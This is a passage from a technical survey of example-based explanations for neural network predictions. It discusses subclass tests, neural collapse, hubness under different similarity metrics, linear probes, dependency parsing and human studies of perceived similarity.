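When cosine similarity in MobileNetV2's last hidden layer pairs a cat with a ship, the cause could be either the metric or the network. The layer may clearly separate cats from ships in a way that cosine similarity doesn't capture. Or it may barely separate them, in which case a ship is about as close a match for the cat as another cat would be.

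The subclass test counts both cases against the metric, but changing the metric can't always make explanations both plausible and faithful. If a network gives cats and frogs practically the same activations, the designer has to choose between showing a cat, which is plausible, and a frog, which is faithful.

A network can also give cats and ships different activations without using the difference to compute its output. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the last-layer weights for two merged classes. The prediction depends on the last hidden layer $h$ only through $\langle w_A - w_B, h \rangle$, plus a constant. If $w_A - w_B$ is (1, 0), and cats have activations near (2, 1) and ships near (2, −1), both have an inner product of about 2 and get nearly the same probabilities. A metric that compares activations will easily match a cat with another cat. That match reflects a real difference between the network's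 activations for cats and ships, but this difference had no effect on the last step of the prediction.

### Evidence from two-dimensional plots

Hanawa and colleagues accept that their test requires a network whose internal representations distinguish subclasses. To check this, they plotted the activations of all the hidden layers with UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours close. The plots show relatively clear clusters for MNIST and TREC, but clusters without definite boundaries for CIFAR-10 and AG News.

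The plots are weak evidence that the networks capture the subclasses. The researchers require only that the subclasses are not mixed completely at random, and they give no number for how well each network meets this standard. A two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances between points with hundreds of coordinates, so groups that overlap in a plot may be separate in the network, and a wide gap may exaggerate a small difference. The plots also combine all the layers, including early ones that stay close to the input. On MNIST, all-layer cosine similarity ranks the training images much the same way in a trained network as in a randomly initialised one, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Training may therefore contribute little to the clear clusters of digits.

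The same study's success rates are more informative. On CIFAR-10, comparing all of MobileNetV2's hidden layers finds the right subclass far more often than comparing pixels does, so the layers must bring out differences that are hard to see in the pixels. On Vehicle, the hidden layers and the raw inputs do about equally well, so there is no sign that the network separates the subclasses better than its inputs do.

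The CIFAR-10 result would mean less if the first round of training, on the whole training set, used the original ten labels. Two details suggest that it used the merged ones. First, Hanawa and colleagues describe the same pre-training for logistic regression as for the networks, but logistic regression has one set of weights per class, so weights learned for ten classes don't fit a two-class model. Second, if MobileNetV2 had first learned all ten labels, its last hidden layer would have separated the ten classes almost perfectly, and the second round of training would have had to destroy most of that separation. Neither detail is conclusive, because the researchers could have carried over only the networks' hidden layers, and training on merged labels can destroy such separation.

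### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven datasets. They kept training the networks long after they classified practically every training image correctly. During this late phase, the last-hidden-layer activations of each class shrank towards a single point, the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. The last-layer weights for each class lined up with its mean, and the networks increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call these changes neural collapse.

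They measure the shrinkage by

$$\frac{1}{C} \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Roughly speaking, this is the variation within classes divided by the variation between them, and it falls towards zero as a network collapses.

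Under complete collapse, subclass matching in the last hidden layer would succeed only by chance. Every training image with the merged label A, whether of a cat or a ship, would have the same activations $\mu_A$. A new cat with activations $h_{\text{test}}$ would therefore be the same distance, $\lVert h_{\text{test}} - \mu_A \rVert$, from all of these images. They would also tie under cosine similarity and last-layer Grad-Cos. If the metric breaks ties at random, its expected success rate is that of a random pick from the right merged class, which is 20% when ten classes become two.

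The ties arise even if the new cat lies far from $\mu_A$, because only training images can become explanations. This matters because Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found on five image datasets that test images don't collapse even when training images do. They also explain that if test images did collapse in a network that had learned to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the objects, all images would land on one of two points, and no classifier that used only those activations could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten original classes.

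Real training stops before the activations of a class become identical, and a metric can rank images by the small differences that remain. Write the new cat's activations as $\mu_A + e$ and a training image's as $\mu_A + \delta$. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 - 2\langle e, \delta \rangle + \lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every training image. If the training images have collapsed much further than the new one, $\delta$ is much shorter than $e$, and the last term has little effect on the ranking. The ranking then depends mostly on the dot product $\langle e, \delta \rangle$, which favours the training images farthest from the class mean. A few atypical images could therefore become hubs, even though the designer chose squared distance to avoid that problem.

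How far networks collapse in practice varies a lot. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that Papyan and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet, even though they used only 600 ImageNet photographs per class. The paper adds that they didn't use data augmentation, a common practice of training on altered copies of the images, which increases the variation within classes. In *The Sign Code* (2026), most of the fully connected networks trained for 80 passes through a set of house-number photographs still had a ratio above 1.

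There is also a theoretical reason to expect incomplete collapse. The training loss often penalizes large last-layer weights. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), a network can then keep reducing its loss by enlarging the activations and shrinking those weights, without pulling the members of each class together.

Earlier layers seem to collapse less. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the third layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer least. They call the experiment preliminary, but *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites later work that also found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. This fits with MobileNetV2 getting better subclass scores when the metric compares all layers. Collapse probably doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because the small CIFAR-10 network scores 33% in its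 last hidden layer, about the same as MobileNetV2, and with only 12,000 parameters it is unlikely to have fitted its training images well enough to collapse.

### Subclasses that survive coarse labels

Even when variation within a class is low, what remains can still distinguish subclasses. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships and dogs with aeroplanes, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the measures of Papyan and colleagues, the last hidden layer's representations collapsed into five clusters. But within each cluster, images from the same original class remained closer together than images from different original classes.

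Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the original classes without using their labels. They took the last-layer activations of each merged class, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, and split them into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm, giving ten groups in total. Next they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to assign images to these groups. On new images, the probe identified the original class with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start.

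If the layer had collapsed completely, no probe could have exceeded 50%, because each pair would have occupied a single point. The researchers matched the groups to the original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, but two groups per pair allow only 32 matchings, far too few for guessing to reach 93%. The clusters were also still visible in the plots after 1,000 passes through the training data.

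The order of events during training helps to explain this. The network's activations first formed groups that matched the ten original classes, and the merged labels pulled these groups together only later. Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, randomly splitting each class in two so that the network had twenty labels to learn, and the activations again formed ten groups first. Images of cats resemble one another, and a network picks up on the resemblance whether or not it helps predict the labels.

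They also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and inputs from four clusters, two for each label. After training by gradient descent, inputs from the same cluster are, with high probability, much closer together in the hidden layer than inputs from different clusters with the same label. Training aligns the weights more with the cluster centres than with the random noise in individual inputs. The proof assumes that the four centres are perpendicular and that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples. Clusters with perpendicular centres have little in common, so the theorem fits subclasses such as cats and ships better than subclasses such as cats and frogs.

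Natural classes behave differently from randomly merged ones. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs in 20 official groups of five, and Yang and colleagues trained the same type of network on it using only the group labels. In one group, bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another, crabs mixed with lobsters, while the other three kinds of animal were more distinct. When they put the 100 classes into 20 random groups instead, the subclasses separated much better. This comparison rests on t-SNE plots without numbers, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the UMAP plots. But it supports the suspicion that random merging overstates how well a metric would match a cat with another cat when both are labelled "animal".

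The network mixed subclasses that people also find similar. A lobster shown to explain the prediction for a crab fails the subclass test, but few viewers would call it absurd. If this pattern holds generally, the dilemma is mildest where a network is most likely to merge subclasses. Cats and frogs are less alike than crabs and lobsters, which the network mixed, but more alike than cats and ships, which it kept apart. The plots don't show which of these pairs they are closer to.

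Hui and colleagues used a natural division, training a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, including cats and frogs. They saved copies at different stages of training, then trained each copy further to recognise all eight kinds. The more collapsed copies gave worse results, which suggests that learning the two broad labels gradually removes information about subclasses, or at least makes it harder to use. Because the further training changed the whole network, the experiment doesn't measure how much information about cats and frogs the last hidden layer contained.

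The type of network matters too. Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet, but not in VGG, an older design. Hui and colleagues had found that VGG's activations for CIFAR-10 kept noticeable variation within each class when they trained it on the usual ten labels. The two experiments used different labels, but together their results suggest that a network can keep variation within a class without separating its subclasses, so measuring the collapse ratio can't replace looking for the subclasses directly.

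### Why a probe can succeed where a metric fails

A linear probe recovered 93% of the original classes from the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, while cosine similarity found the right original class for only 32% of inputs in the last hidden layer of MobileNetV2. The networks and training differed, and five merged labels carry more information than two. But some of the gap could arise even within one network, because a probe can ignore differences unrelated to subclasses, while those differences still affect a similarity metric.

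For example, suppose the first of two activations is 0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every ship, and the second varies with the brightness of the background. A new cat has activations (0.1, 0.5), a training cat has (0.1, 0.1) and a training ship has (−0.1, 0.4). The new cat is 0.40 from the training cat and about 0.22 from the ship, so the ship becomes the explanation. A probe that uses only the first activation would still separate every cat from every ship.

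The metric may not be wrong here. The layer's activations differ between cats and ships, but the background affects them much more. A metric that magnified the difference between cats and ships would give more plausible explanations by weighting it more heavily than the network's own activations do. The ship is a fair result if the network relies on the background, but misleading if the background doesn't affect the output.

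A nearest-neighbour search would probably have found the subclasses in the network that Yang and colleagues studied. t-SNE places points based on which ones are close together in the original layer, so it could hardly have produced such accurate clusters if most cats had ships as their nearest neighbours. But Yang and colleagues ran no nearest-neighbour test, and Hanawa and colleagues trained no probes, so no network has both a probe result and a nearest-neighbour result.

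### Hidden stratification

Merged classes are artificial, but many ordinary classes also contain unlabelled subclasses that affect how well a classifier works. This is called hidden stratification. Suppose some of the chest X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have a chest tube to treat it. A network might learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, while its average accuracy could still look good. A doctor shown an X-ray with a tube as the explanation for a patient without one would have good reason to object, because the tube may affect the classifier's accuracy as well as the image's appearance.

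*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) showed that a classifier's own activations can help to find such groups. According to Yang and colleagues, Sohoni's group found that the subclasses of a class often formed separate clusters in the last hidden layer, and used these clusters to improve results for the subclasses on which the classifier did badly. Sohoni's group attributed the separation to large differences in accuracy between the subclasses. That makes sense, since a network can't perform much better on treated patients than on untreated ones if it gives both the same activations. But Yang and colleagues found that subclasses can separate even when the classifier is equally accurate on them.

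This connection is encouraging for explanations based on activations. If a classifier performs much worse on one subclass, its last hidden layer must distinguish that subclass to some extent, so a metric could detect the difference. The connection is less encouraging for Hanawa's test, which excludes wrong predictions and therefore many members of that subclass.

Other methods find subclasses using information from outside the classifier. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) takes a description of each image from a separate pre-trained model such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. It combines this description with the classifier's predicted probabilities and groups the images by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. A setting controls how much weight the probabilities get. Because the procedure needs no labels, it could supply subclasses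 for a subclass test on real data, where no classes have been merged. But the separate model's descriptions might reflect a mark in the corner of an X-ray that doesn't affect the classifier. Failing to match X-rays by that mark would not be a fault in a metric, so checking what the classifier itself distinguishes is more important when the subclasses come from outside it.

### Measuring the network alongside the metric

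A linear probe would make the subclass test much easier to interpret. The researcher trains it on the original labels, using the same activations that the metric compares, and reports its accuracy on the test inputs alongside the metric's success rate. If the probe does no better than picking a random subclass from the correct merged class, the layer contains little accessible information about subclasses, and a low success rate isn't due to the metric. If the probe does well but the metric does badly, the activations do distinguish the subclasses, but the metric either misses that distinction or is dominated by other differences.

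A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, because the subclasses may be easy to distinguish in the raw inputs. Hanawa and colleagues' logistic regression models for the original labels are in effect linear probes on raw inputs, and their accuracy is 35% on CIFAR-10, 77% on Vehicle, 80% on AG News, 81% on TREC, 92% on MNIST and 97% on Segment. A probe with 90% accuracy on a network's hidden layer would therefore be strong evidence of learned structure on CIFAR-10 but no evidence of it on MNIST. A second probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network would show how much of the result comes from training. Probing each layer separately would avoid the main ambiguity in the UMAP plots.

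A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the distinction. This is easy to check in the last hidden layer by computing the dot product of $w_A - w_B$ with the difference between the average activations of cats and ships. In the earlier example, with cats at (2, 1) and ships at (2, −1), the result is zero, so the difference between the averages doesn't affect the prediction at that layer.

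Testing earlier layers takes an experiment, because a network may have to recognise cats and ships separately before it can assign both to class A. A researcher could remove from an intermediate layer the directions that a probe uses to tell cats from ships, run the rest of the network, and count how many predictions change, then repeat this with the same number of random directions as a control. If removing the cat–ship directions changes no more predictions than the control does, the network probably isn't relying on that distinction in that layer, and matching a cat with a cat there makes the explanation more plausible but no more faithful.

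## Tests on real labels the model never saw

Random merging produces classes such as "cat or ship", which nobody would use outside an experiment. Some datasets don't need it because people have already labelled them twice, for example once by broad category and once by species. A researcher can train the model on one set of labels, hide the other, and check whether the input and the retrieved example have the same hidden label. People distinguished these subclasses for their own purposes. Members of a class also share whatever led people to group them, unlike members of the classes that Hanawa et al. and Yolcu et al. built at random.

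### Links between words

*Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) applied the subclass test to programs that find the grammatical links in a sentence. Each link, called a dependency edge, joins a word to its head, the word it depends on. In "wrote novels", "novels" depends on its head, "wrote". Linguists also give each edge a type. For example, "novels" is the object of "wrote", and in "the novels", "the" is the determiner of "novels".

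The parser learned to pick the most likely head for each word in a sentence, but its training data omit the types of the links. All correct edges therefore form one class, and the hidden types are its subclasses. If the parser links "wrote" to "novels", a training edge that links "published" to "books" passes the subclass test because "novels" and "books" are both objects, but an edge that links "novels" to "the" fails.

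An ordinary parser scores a possible edge by taking the dot product of the edge's vector with learned weights. Ouchi and colleagues replace the weights with the training edges themselves. If $h_e$ is the vector for a possible edge $e$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all correct edges in the training data, the score is

$$s(e) = \sum_{e' \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{sim}(h_e, h_{e'}),$$

where the similarity is a dot product or a cosine multiplied by a constant. They also trained parsers with weights and then swapped the weights for training edges at prediction time, which is close to what Caruana's group did in 1999. The table shows all four combinations on two hand-parsed collections of English, the Penn Treebank and English Universal Dependencies (UD). The figures are percentages.

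| Trained with | Similarity | Correct heads, Penn | Same type, Penn | Correct heads, UD | Same type, UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dot product | 96.4 | 1.8 | 90.9 | 16.4 |
| Weights | Cosine | 93.0 | 67.5 | 88.1 | 51.5 |
| Training edges | Dot product | 96.4 | 7.0 | 91.1 | 3.9 |
| Training edges | Cosine | 96.4 | 71.6 | 91.0 | 54.0 |

The two parsers trained with edges are almost equally accurate, but the cosine version finds an edge of the right type about ten times as often on the Penn Treebank and about fourteen times as often on UD. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

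Switching to cosine can lower accuracy, though. When Ouchi and colleagues took parsers trained with weights and replaced the weights with cosine similarity to training edges, average accuracy over 13 languages fell from 89.0% to 83.0%. In Russian it fell from 94.1% to 57.7%.

The scores for matching types are also stricter than those of Hanawa and colleagues, because Ouchi and colleagues count every wrongly parsed edge as a failure instead of leaving it out. Dividing each score by the parser's accuracy corrects for this only roughly, because the two figures come from different parts of the data. After this correction, the parser trained with edges, using cosine, finds the right type for about 74% of correct edges on the Penn Treebank and 59% on UD, compared with 73% and 58% for the one trained with weights. Better parsing accounts for more than half, but not all, of the difference between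 the two parsers' original scores.

The 74% figure is harder to judge. A random training edge matches the input's type with probability $\sum_t p_t^2$, where $p_t$ is the share of edges with type $t$. With ten equally common types that would be 10%, but real annotation schemes have several dozen types of very unequal frequency. A better baseline would look up another edge with the same dependent word, since "the" is nearly always a determiner, but Ouchi and colleagues don't report one. Their parser also builds on BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, so it may have represented many of these distinctions before it learned to parse. But BERT didn't learn them from the hidden labels, whereas the models in some of the image experiments may have learned from theirs.

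Some of the failures look reasonable. For the link between "appeal" and "your" in "your appeal is", the cosine parser retrieved the link between "food" and "The" in "The food was". The example fails because the annotators label "your" a possessive modifier and "the" a determiner. But both words come before a noun and help identify what it refers to, and many English grammars class "your" as a determiner too, so a user might well accept the example.

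Ouchi and colleagues present the retrieved edges as the reasons for the prediction, since this parser, unlike most networks, really does use its training examples to predict. But the formula for the score weakens this claim. With either similarity, adding up the comparisons with every training edge gives the same result as one comparison with the sum of their vectors:

$$\sum_{e' \in \mathcal{A}} \langle h_e, h_{e'} \rangle = \Big\langle h_e, \sum_{e' \in \mathcal{A}} h_{e'} \Big\rangle.$$

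For cosine, the shortcut first scales each vector to length 1. The researchers use it to run the parser quickly when no explanation is needed. It means that the displayed edge, though the largest of 204,585 terms on UD, may be a tiny part of the total. In a separate experiment on four unfamiliar kinds of text, they had the cosine parser compare each possible edge with the edges of one randomly chosen training sentence. It found 83.7% of heads, compared with 83.8% when it used all the training sentences, so the parser rarely needs the specific edge it displays.

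### Counting hubs

The dot-product parsers fail mainly because of hubs, which long vectors tend to produce. To measure hubs, Ouchi and colleagues counted, for each training edge $x$, the queries that have $x$ among their ten nearest neighbours, written $N_{10}(x)$. With 25,148 queries from UD and 204,585 training edges, the average count is about 1.2.

| Trained with | Similarity | Highest count | Share of queries |
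|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dot product | 19,407 | 77% |
| Weights | Cosine | 82 | 0.3% |
| Training edges | Dot product | 22,493 | 89% |
| Training edges | Cosine | 34 | 0.1% |

The hub with 19,407 appearances marks "find" as the main word of a sentence that begins "Please find". The parser retrieved it for a link inside the name "Jennifer M. Anderson" and for another inside the phrase "after all".

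A hub can push the success rate below that of a random pick. If one training edge were the explanation for every query, the success rate would be the share of queries with that edge's type, which could be close to zero for a rare type. This probably explains the 3.9% success rate on UD. The main hub there is the edge between "said" and "airlifted", which presumably links a verb of speech to what somebody said, and few edges are of that type.

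A Japanese report on hubs and explainability, by 佐藤, 大内 and colleagues (2021), in *事例ベース推論を行うニューラルモデルの説明性とハブ現象の関係*, measures hubs across a whole training set by the skewness of the counts:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k - \mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$ over the training examples. The skewness is high when a few examples appear far more often than the rest, and the researchers say that hubs become obvious to the eye above about 20. They trained networks on randomly merged classes from three image datasets and one collection of newsgroup posts, and predicted by a vote of the ten nearest training examples.

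With the dot product, skewness based on the single nearest neighbour ranged from 62 to 164, and success on the subclass test ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. With cosine, skewness ranged from 3 to 12 and success from 0.59 to 0.99. Accuracy with the two measures differed by at most two percentage points. In one CIFAR-10 network, one photograph of a cat was the nearest neighbour of 2,526 of the 5,000 test images. Showing this cat as an explanation is faithful because the neighbours' votes determine the prediction, but the cat makes little sense as the reason for the label given to an image of an aeroplane.

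Squared distance can produce hubs too, and the success rate may barely reflect them. 佐藤 and colleagues found a photograph of a ship that was the nearest neighbour of 263 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 13% of those images passed the subclass test, compared with 64% of all test images. The ship had the shortest vector in its merged class, whereas the cat had the longest. In another experiment, which used photographs of clothing and a smaller training set, the skewness under squared distance varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, while accuracy hardly changed. Hub counts take little computation once the neighbours are known, so reports should include them alongside the success rate.

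### Fine-tuned language models

A language model predicts text rather than a class, but its training examples often have labels that it never sees. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, used such labels to test attribution methods on fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a smaller set of prompts and responses. A method passes if the training example it ranks first has the same label as the test example. This is closer to the subclass test, since the model never learned to predict the labels, although the researchers describe it as an extension of the identical class test.

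The tests used three datasets. In FLAN, which has 66 language tasks, each example's label is its task. In Tulu, which combines 12 datasets, the label is the dataset the example came from. In SafeRLHF, the label marks a response as safe or unsafe.

The comparison includes three methods. LoGra is a version of the influence function that compresses gradients to 1,152 or 18,432 numbers and scales the resulting vectors to the same length, much as RelatIF does. GTE-Small is a general text-embedding model, which maps related texts to nearby vectors. AirRep, the researchers' own method, is GTE-Small trained further to predict how fine-tuning on different subsets of data changes a language model's loss. The figures are again percentages.

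| Method | Same task (FLAN) | Same source (Tulu) | Same safety label (SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers | 85.4 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| GTE-Small | 50.6 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| AirRep | 86.4 | 88.2 | 87.2 |

GTE-Small scores best on SafeRLHF without access to the language model under study, so its success can't reflect how that model works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rules out explanations based on outside metrics by requiring that similarity scores come from the model's own representation. Even then, it claims only that the model represents the examples similarly, not that they caused the output.

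Sun and colleagues attribute AirRep's lower score on SafeRLHF to its training data, which contained no harmful content. They also measured how well each method predicted the losses of models they fine-tuned on 100 random subsets of the data. On SafeRLHF, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.27 for GTE-Small and 0.46 for AirRep. So AirRep's extra training improved its predictions of the data's effects but made it slightly worse at matching safety labels. On FLAN, the training improved both, raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.21 and the share of matching tasks from 51% to 86%. Examples of the same task may well affect each other more during fine-tuning, but the SafeRLHF result shows that a better label score doesn't guarantee a better estimate of influence.

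The strictness of the test also depends on the labels. The SafeRLHF test set is half safe and half unsafe, so a random pick passes half the time, whatever the balance of the training data. The dataset distinguishes 19 categories of harm, but the test treats them all as "unsafe", so an example of a completely different harm would pass. FLAN's labels, by contrast, can be too narrow. Its 66 tasks include three rounds of one dataset, ANLI, all of which involve judging whether one statement follows from another. An example from the second round would presumably fail as an explanation for an input from the first, although few users would see the two as different kinds of task.

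### Photographs with broad and narrow labels

The closest match to the cat and the frog comes from image search. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) wanted a shopper who submits a photograph of a husky to get huskies back, even if the network learned only the label "dog". They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100 and found the most similar image to each input by the cosine between last-hidden-layer activations. That image belonged to the input's group for 81.1% of inputs and to its original class, one of 100, for 37.1%.

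Each group contains five classes, so picking at random within the right group would reduce the 81.1% to about 16%. The network therefore preserves some of the distinctions its labels left out, but more than half of the images from the right group are of the wrong class. A network trained on all 100 labels reached 71.8%.

The result was much worse on ImageNet with 11 broad classes, one of which, "dog", covers 118 breeds. A ResNet-50 trained on the broad labels found an image of the right original class for only 21.1% of inputs, compared with 42.8% for a ResNet-50 trained without labels to tell individual images apart. A designer who wants the most plausible example might therefore do better to search with a different network from the one that made the prediction, but the example would then be a less faithful explanation of that prediction.

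Xu and colleagues improved the classifier itself by training it simultaneously on the broad labels and on telling individual images apart. On CIFAR-100, the share of images from the right original class rose from 37.1% to 57.0%, and accuracy on the 20 groups rose slightly, from 85.6% to 86.3%. On ImageNet, the share rose from 21.1% to 51.4%. This is more appealing than a change of metric because the network represents the differences between subclasses more clearly, though it might still not use those differences to choose the broad label.

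How well a network preserves natural subclasses seems to depend heavily on how it was trained. In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same 20 CIFAR-100 groups, but with more varied alterations of the images and for 600 passes through the data, compared with 200 for Xu and colleagues. A weighted vote of the nearest training images identified the original class for 71.8% of test images. Part of the improvement over 37.1% must come from voting among at least ten neighbours instead of relying on one. But the gap is large enough that any single figure for natural subclasses is a poor guide to other networks.

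### Choosing which labels to hide

Real labels remove the arbitrary random grouping, but they leave the choice of how finely to divide a class. Touvron and colleagues' results on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs labeled at seven levels of biological classification, show how much this choice matters. They trained a network on the broadest level, kingdom, which has six values such as animals and plants. Their training method, Grafit, also teaches the network to give altered copies of the same photograph similar representations. They then predicted the label at each level by a vote among the nearest training images.

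| Level of the hidden label | Number of values | Trained on kingdoms | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 25 | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Class | 57 | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Order | 272 | 61.7% | 54.0% |
| Family | 1,118 | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 27.0% | 20.5% |
| Species | 8,142 | 20.4% | 15.9% |

The score of the network trained on kingdoms falls from 94.1% to 20.4% as the hidden labels become narrower, even though the network is the same in every row. Cats and frogs belong to the same phylum, the chordates, but to different biological classes, mammals and amphibians. The frog would therefore pass as an explanation for the cat if the researcher hid the phylum, but fail if the researcher hid the class. The right level for an explanation depends on which differences the user cares about, so it can't be determined from biology. A high score also may not come from what the classifier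 learned, since the network trained without labels reaches 90.0% at the level of phylum without learning about kingdoms.

The broad labels can be just as debatable. CIFAR-100's official groups put buses, trains, bicycles, motorcycles and pickup trucks in one class of vehicles, and streetcars, tractors, tanks, rockets and lawn mowers in another. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) compares this with an alternative that separates "personal" from "transit" vehicles, and considers both valid. Methods for discovering the original classes did about equally well with both. A tractor shown to explain a lawn mower would pass the identical class test under the official grouping and fail under the alternative. A streetcar shown to explain a train would fail under both, because the alternative also separates them, putting streetcars with the personal vehicles. Yet most people would find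 a streetcar a better match for a train than a rocket is.

Some evidence suggests that random groups can substitute for real ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines methods that describe what a single unit in a network responds to. One test removes part of a concept's labels and checks whether a method's score changes. Removing a random part gave almost the same results as removing a real subclass. But that test changes only the labels used for scoring, whereas in a subclass test the grouping also determines what the network learns. Networks trained on CIFAR-100's natural groups separated the original classes less clearly than those trained on random groups.

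A researcher could depend less on any one set of labels by reporting success at several levels, as Touvron and colleagues do. For the cat, this would give separate rates for retrieving another animal, another mammal and another cat. A dog would then earn partial credit, whereas in the ordinary subclass test it counts as no better than a frog.

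## What people make of the examples

It is up to the people who see the explanation to judge whether a dog explains a cat better than a frog does. The subclass test replaces their judgement with a comparison of labels. Ouchi and colleagues, who ran the test on their parser, regard it as a sanity check that catches obvious failures.

No published study seems to have tested this substitute by showing people examples from the right and the wrong subclass and asking which convinced them. A researcher could easily do this by taking photographs that a network has correctly labelled "animal", pairing each with a photograph of the same kind of animal or a different kind, and asking participants how convincing the explanation is. Ideally, some of the mismatched examples would look more like the input than the matched ones do (a ginger fox next to a ginger cat, say), to separate the effect of subclass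 from that of general resemblance.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs AI models to act in place of human participants in studies of explanations. In one study, the model sees a prediction about a census record and the two nearest training examples. Simulated participants would make the missing experiment even cheaper, but somebody would still have to check their answers against real people's.

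Existing human studies measure at least four different outcomes. Perceived similarity is how alike a person finds the input and the example. Conviction is how far the explanation persuades them that the prediction is right. Trust is their willingness to rely on the system in other cases. Decision accuracy is how often they reach the right answer themselves. An example can do well on one of these and poorly on another. A frog might look nothing like the cat and convince nobody, yet still lead a viewer to the right answer because its label is "animal".

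### Teaching a network what looks alike

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) come closest to the missing experiment in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. An accurate classifier can treat two images as neighbours even though they look quite different to people, so the researchers trained a network to predict the class and, at the same time, to reproduce human judgements of similarity.

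They collected these judgements as triplets. Crowdworkers saw a reference image and two candidates, and chose the candidate that looked more like the reference. For photographs of butterflies and moths, 80 workers made 4,000 choices, and for chest X-rays, 100 workers made 2,000. Write $x^r$ for the reference, $x^+$ for the candidate a worker chose and $x^-$ for the other one. The network then minimises

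$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} -\log p(y \mid x) \; + \; (1-\lambda) \sum_{(x^r,\,x^+,\,x^-)} \max\big(d(x^r, x^+) - d(x^r, x^-) + 1,\; 0\big),$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance between two images in the layer that feeds the final classification. The first sum is the usual loss. The second penalises the network unless the chosen candidate is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 1. If the distances are 2.0 and 2.4, the penalty is 0.6, and if they are 2.0 and 3.5, it is zero. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 gives a network that can't classify at all. Liu and colleagues used 0.5.

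The researchers first tried the method on drawings of two fictional insects, with a simulated person whose sense of similarity also depended on details unrelated to the class. When they derived the triplets from the class labels alone, always choosing the candidate from the reference's class, the simulated person preferred the new network's same-class neighbours to an ordinary classifier's only 51% of the time. When they used only triplets whose two candidates shared a class, the figure was 89%. So the useful information was about differences within a class, which the labels don't contain. This supports the idea behind the subclass test, although the researchers built the simulated person's preferences themselves.

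Real people's judgements of similarity also didn't always match the classes. In about 16% of the butterfly and moth triplets and 21% of the X-ray triplets, workers chose an image from the wrong class as more similar than one from the right class. The image they chose would fail the identical class test.

The butterfly photographs show two species, peacock and ringlet, and the moth photographs show two others, tiger and caterpillar. These species are latent subclasses, since the networks learned only the labels "butterfly" and "moth". Liu and colleagues showed 30 people every test photograph alongside two examples from the same class, one from the combined network and one from an ordinary classifier, and asked them to pick the example that looked closer to the photograph. People picked the combined network's example 53.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.0 points, which is only just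 statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often each network's examples matched the input's species. With that figure, the comparison would be close to a direct test of subclass matching. Since the species are known, anyone with the individual answers could pick out the comparisons in which only one example matched and count how often people preferred it. That would still measure only perceived similarity, because nobody asked the participants which example convinced them.

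The X-rays have subclasses too, because the pneumonia class mixes bacterial and viral cases. Here 50 people each made 20 comparisons and chose the combined network's example 51.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 7.3 points, so there is no evidence of a preference. Laypeople probably can't tell the two kinds of pneumonia apart on an X-ray. If so, a metric could pass the subclass test on every input without making its examples look any better to them.

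People prefer some examples of a class to others. In a supplementary experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), 74 participants judged which of two pairs of photographs had influenced an AI's classification more. They preferred pairs that Bayesian Teaching rated as good teaching examples for the category. Their choices are evidence of what seems relevant to people, but not of whether the examples faithfully explain the classification.

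### Deciding with the help of examples

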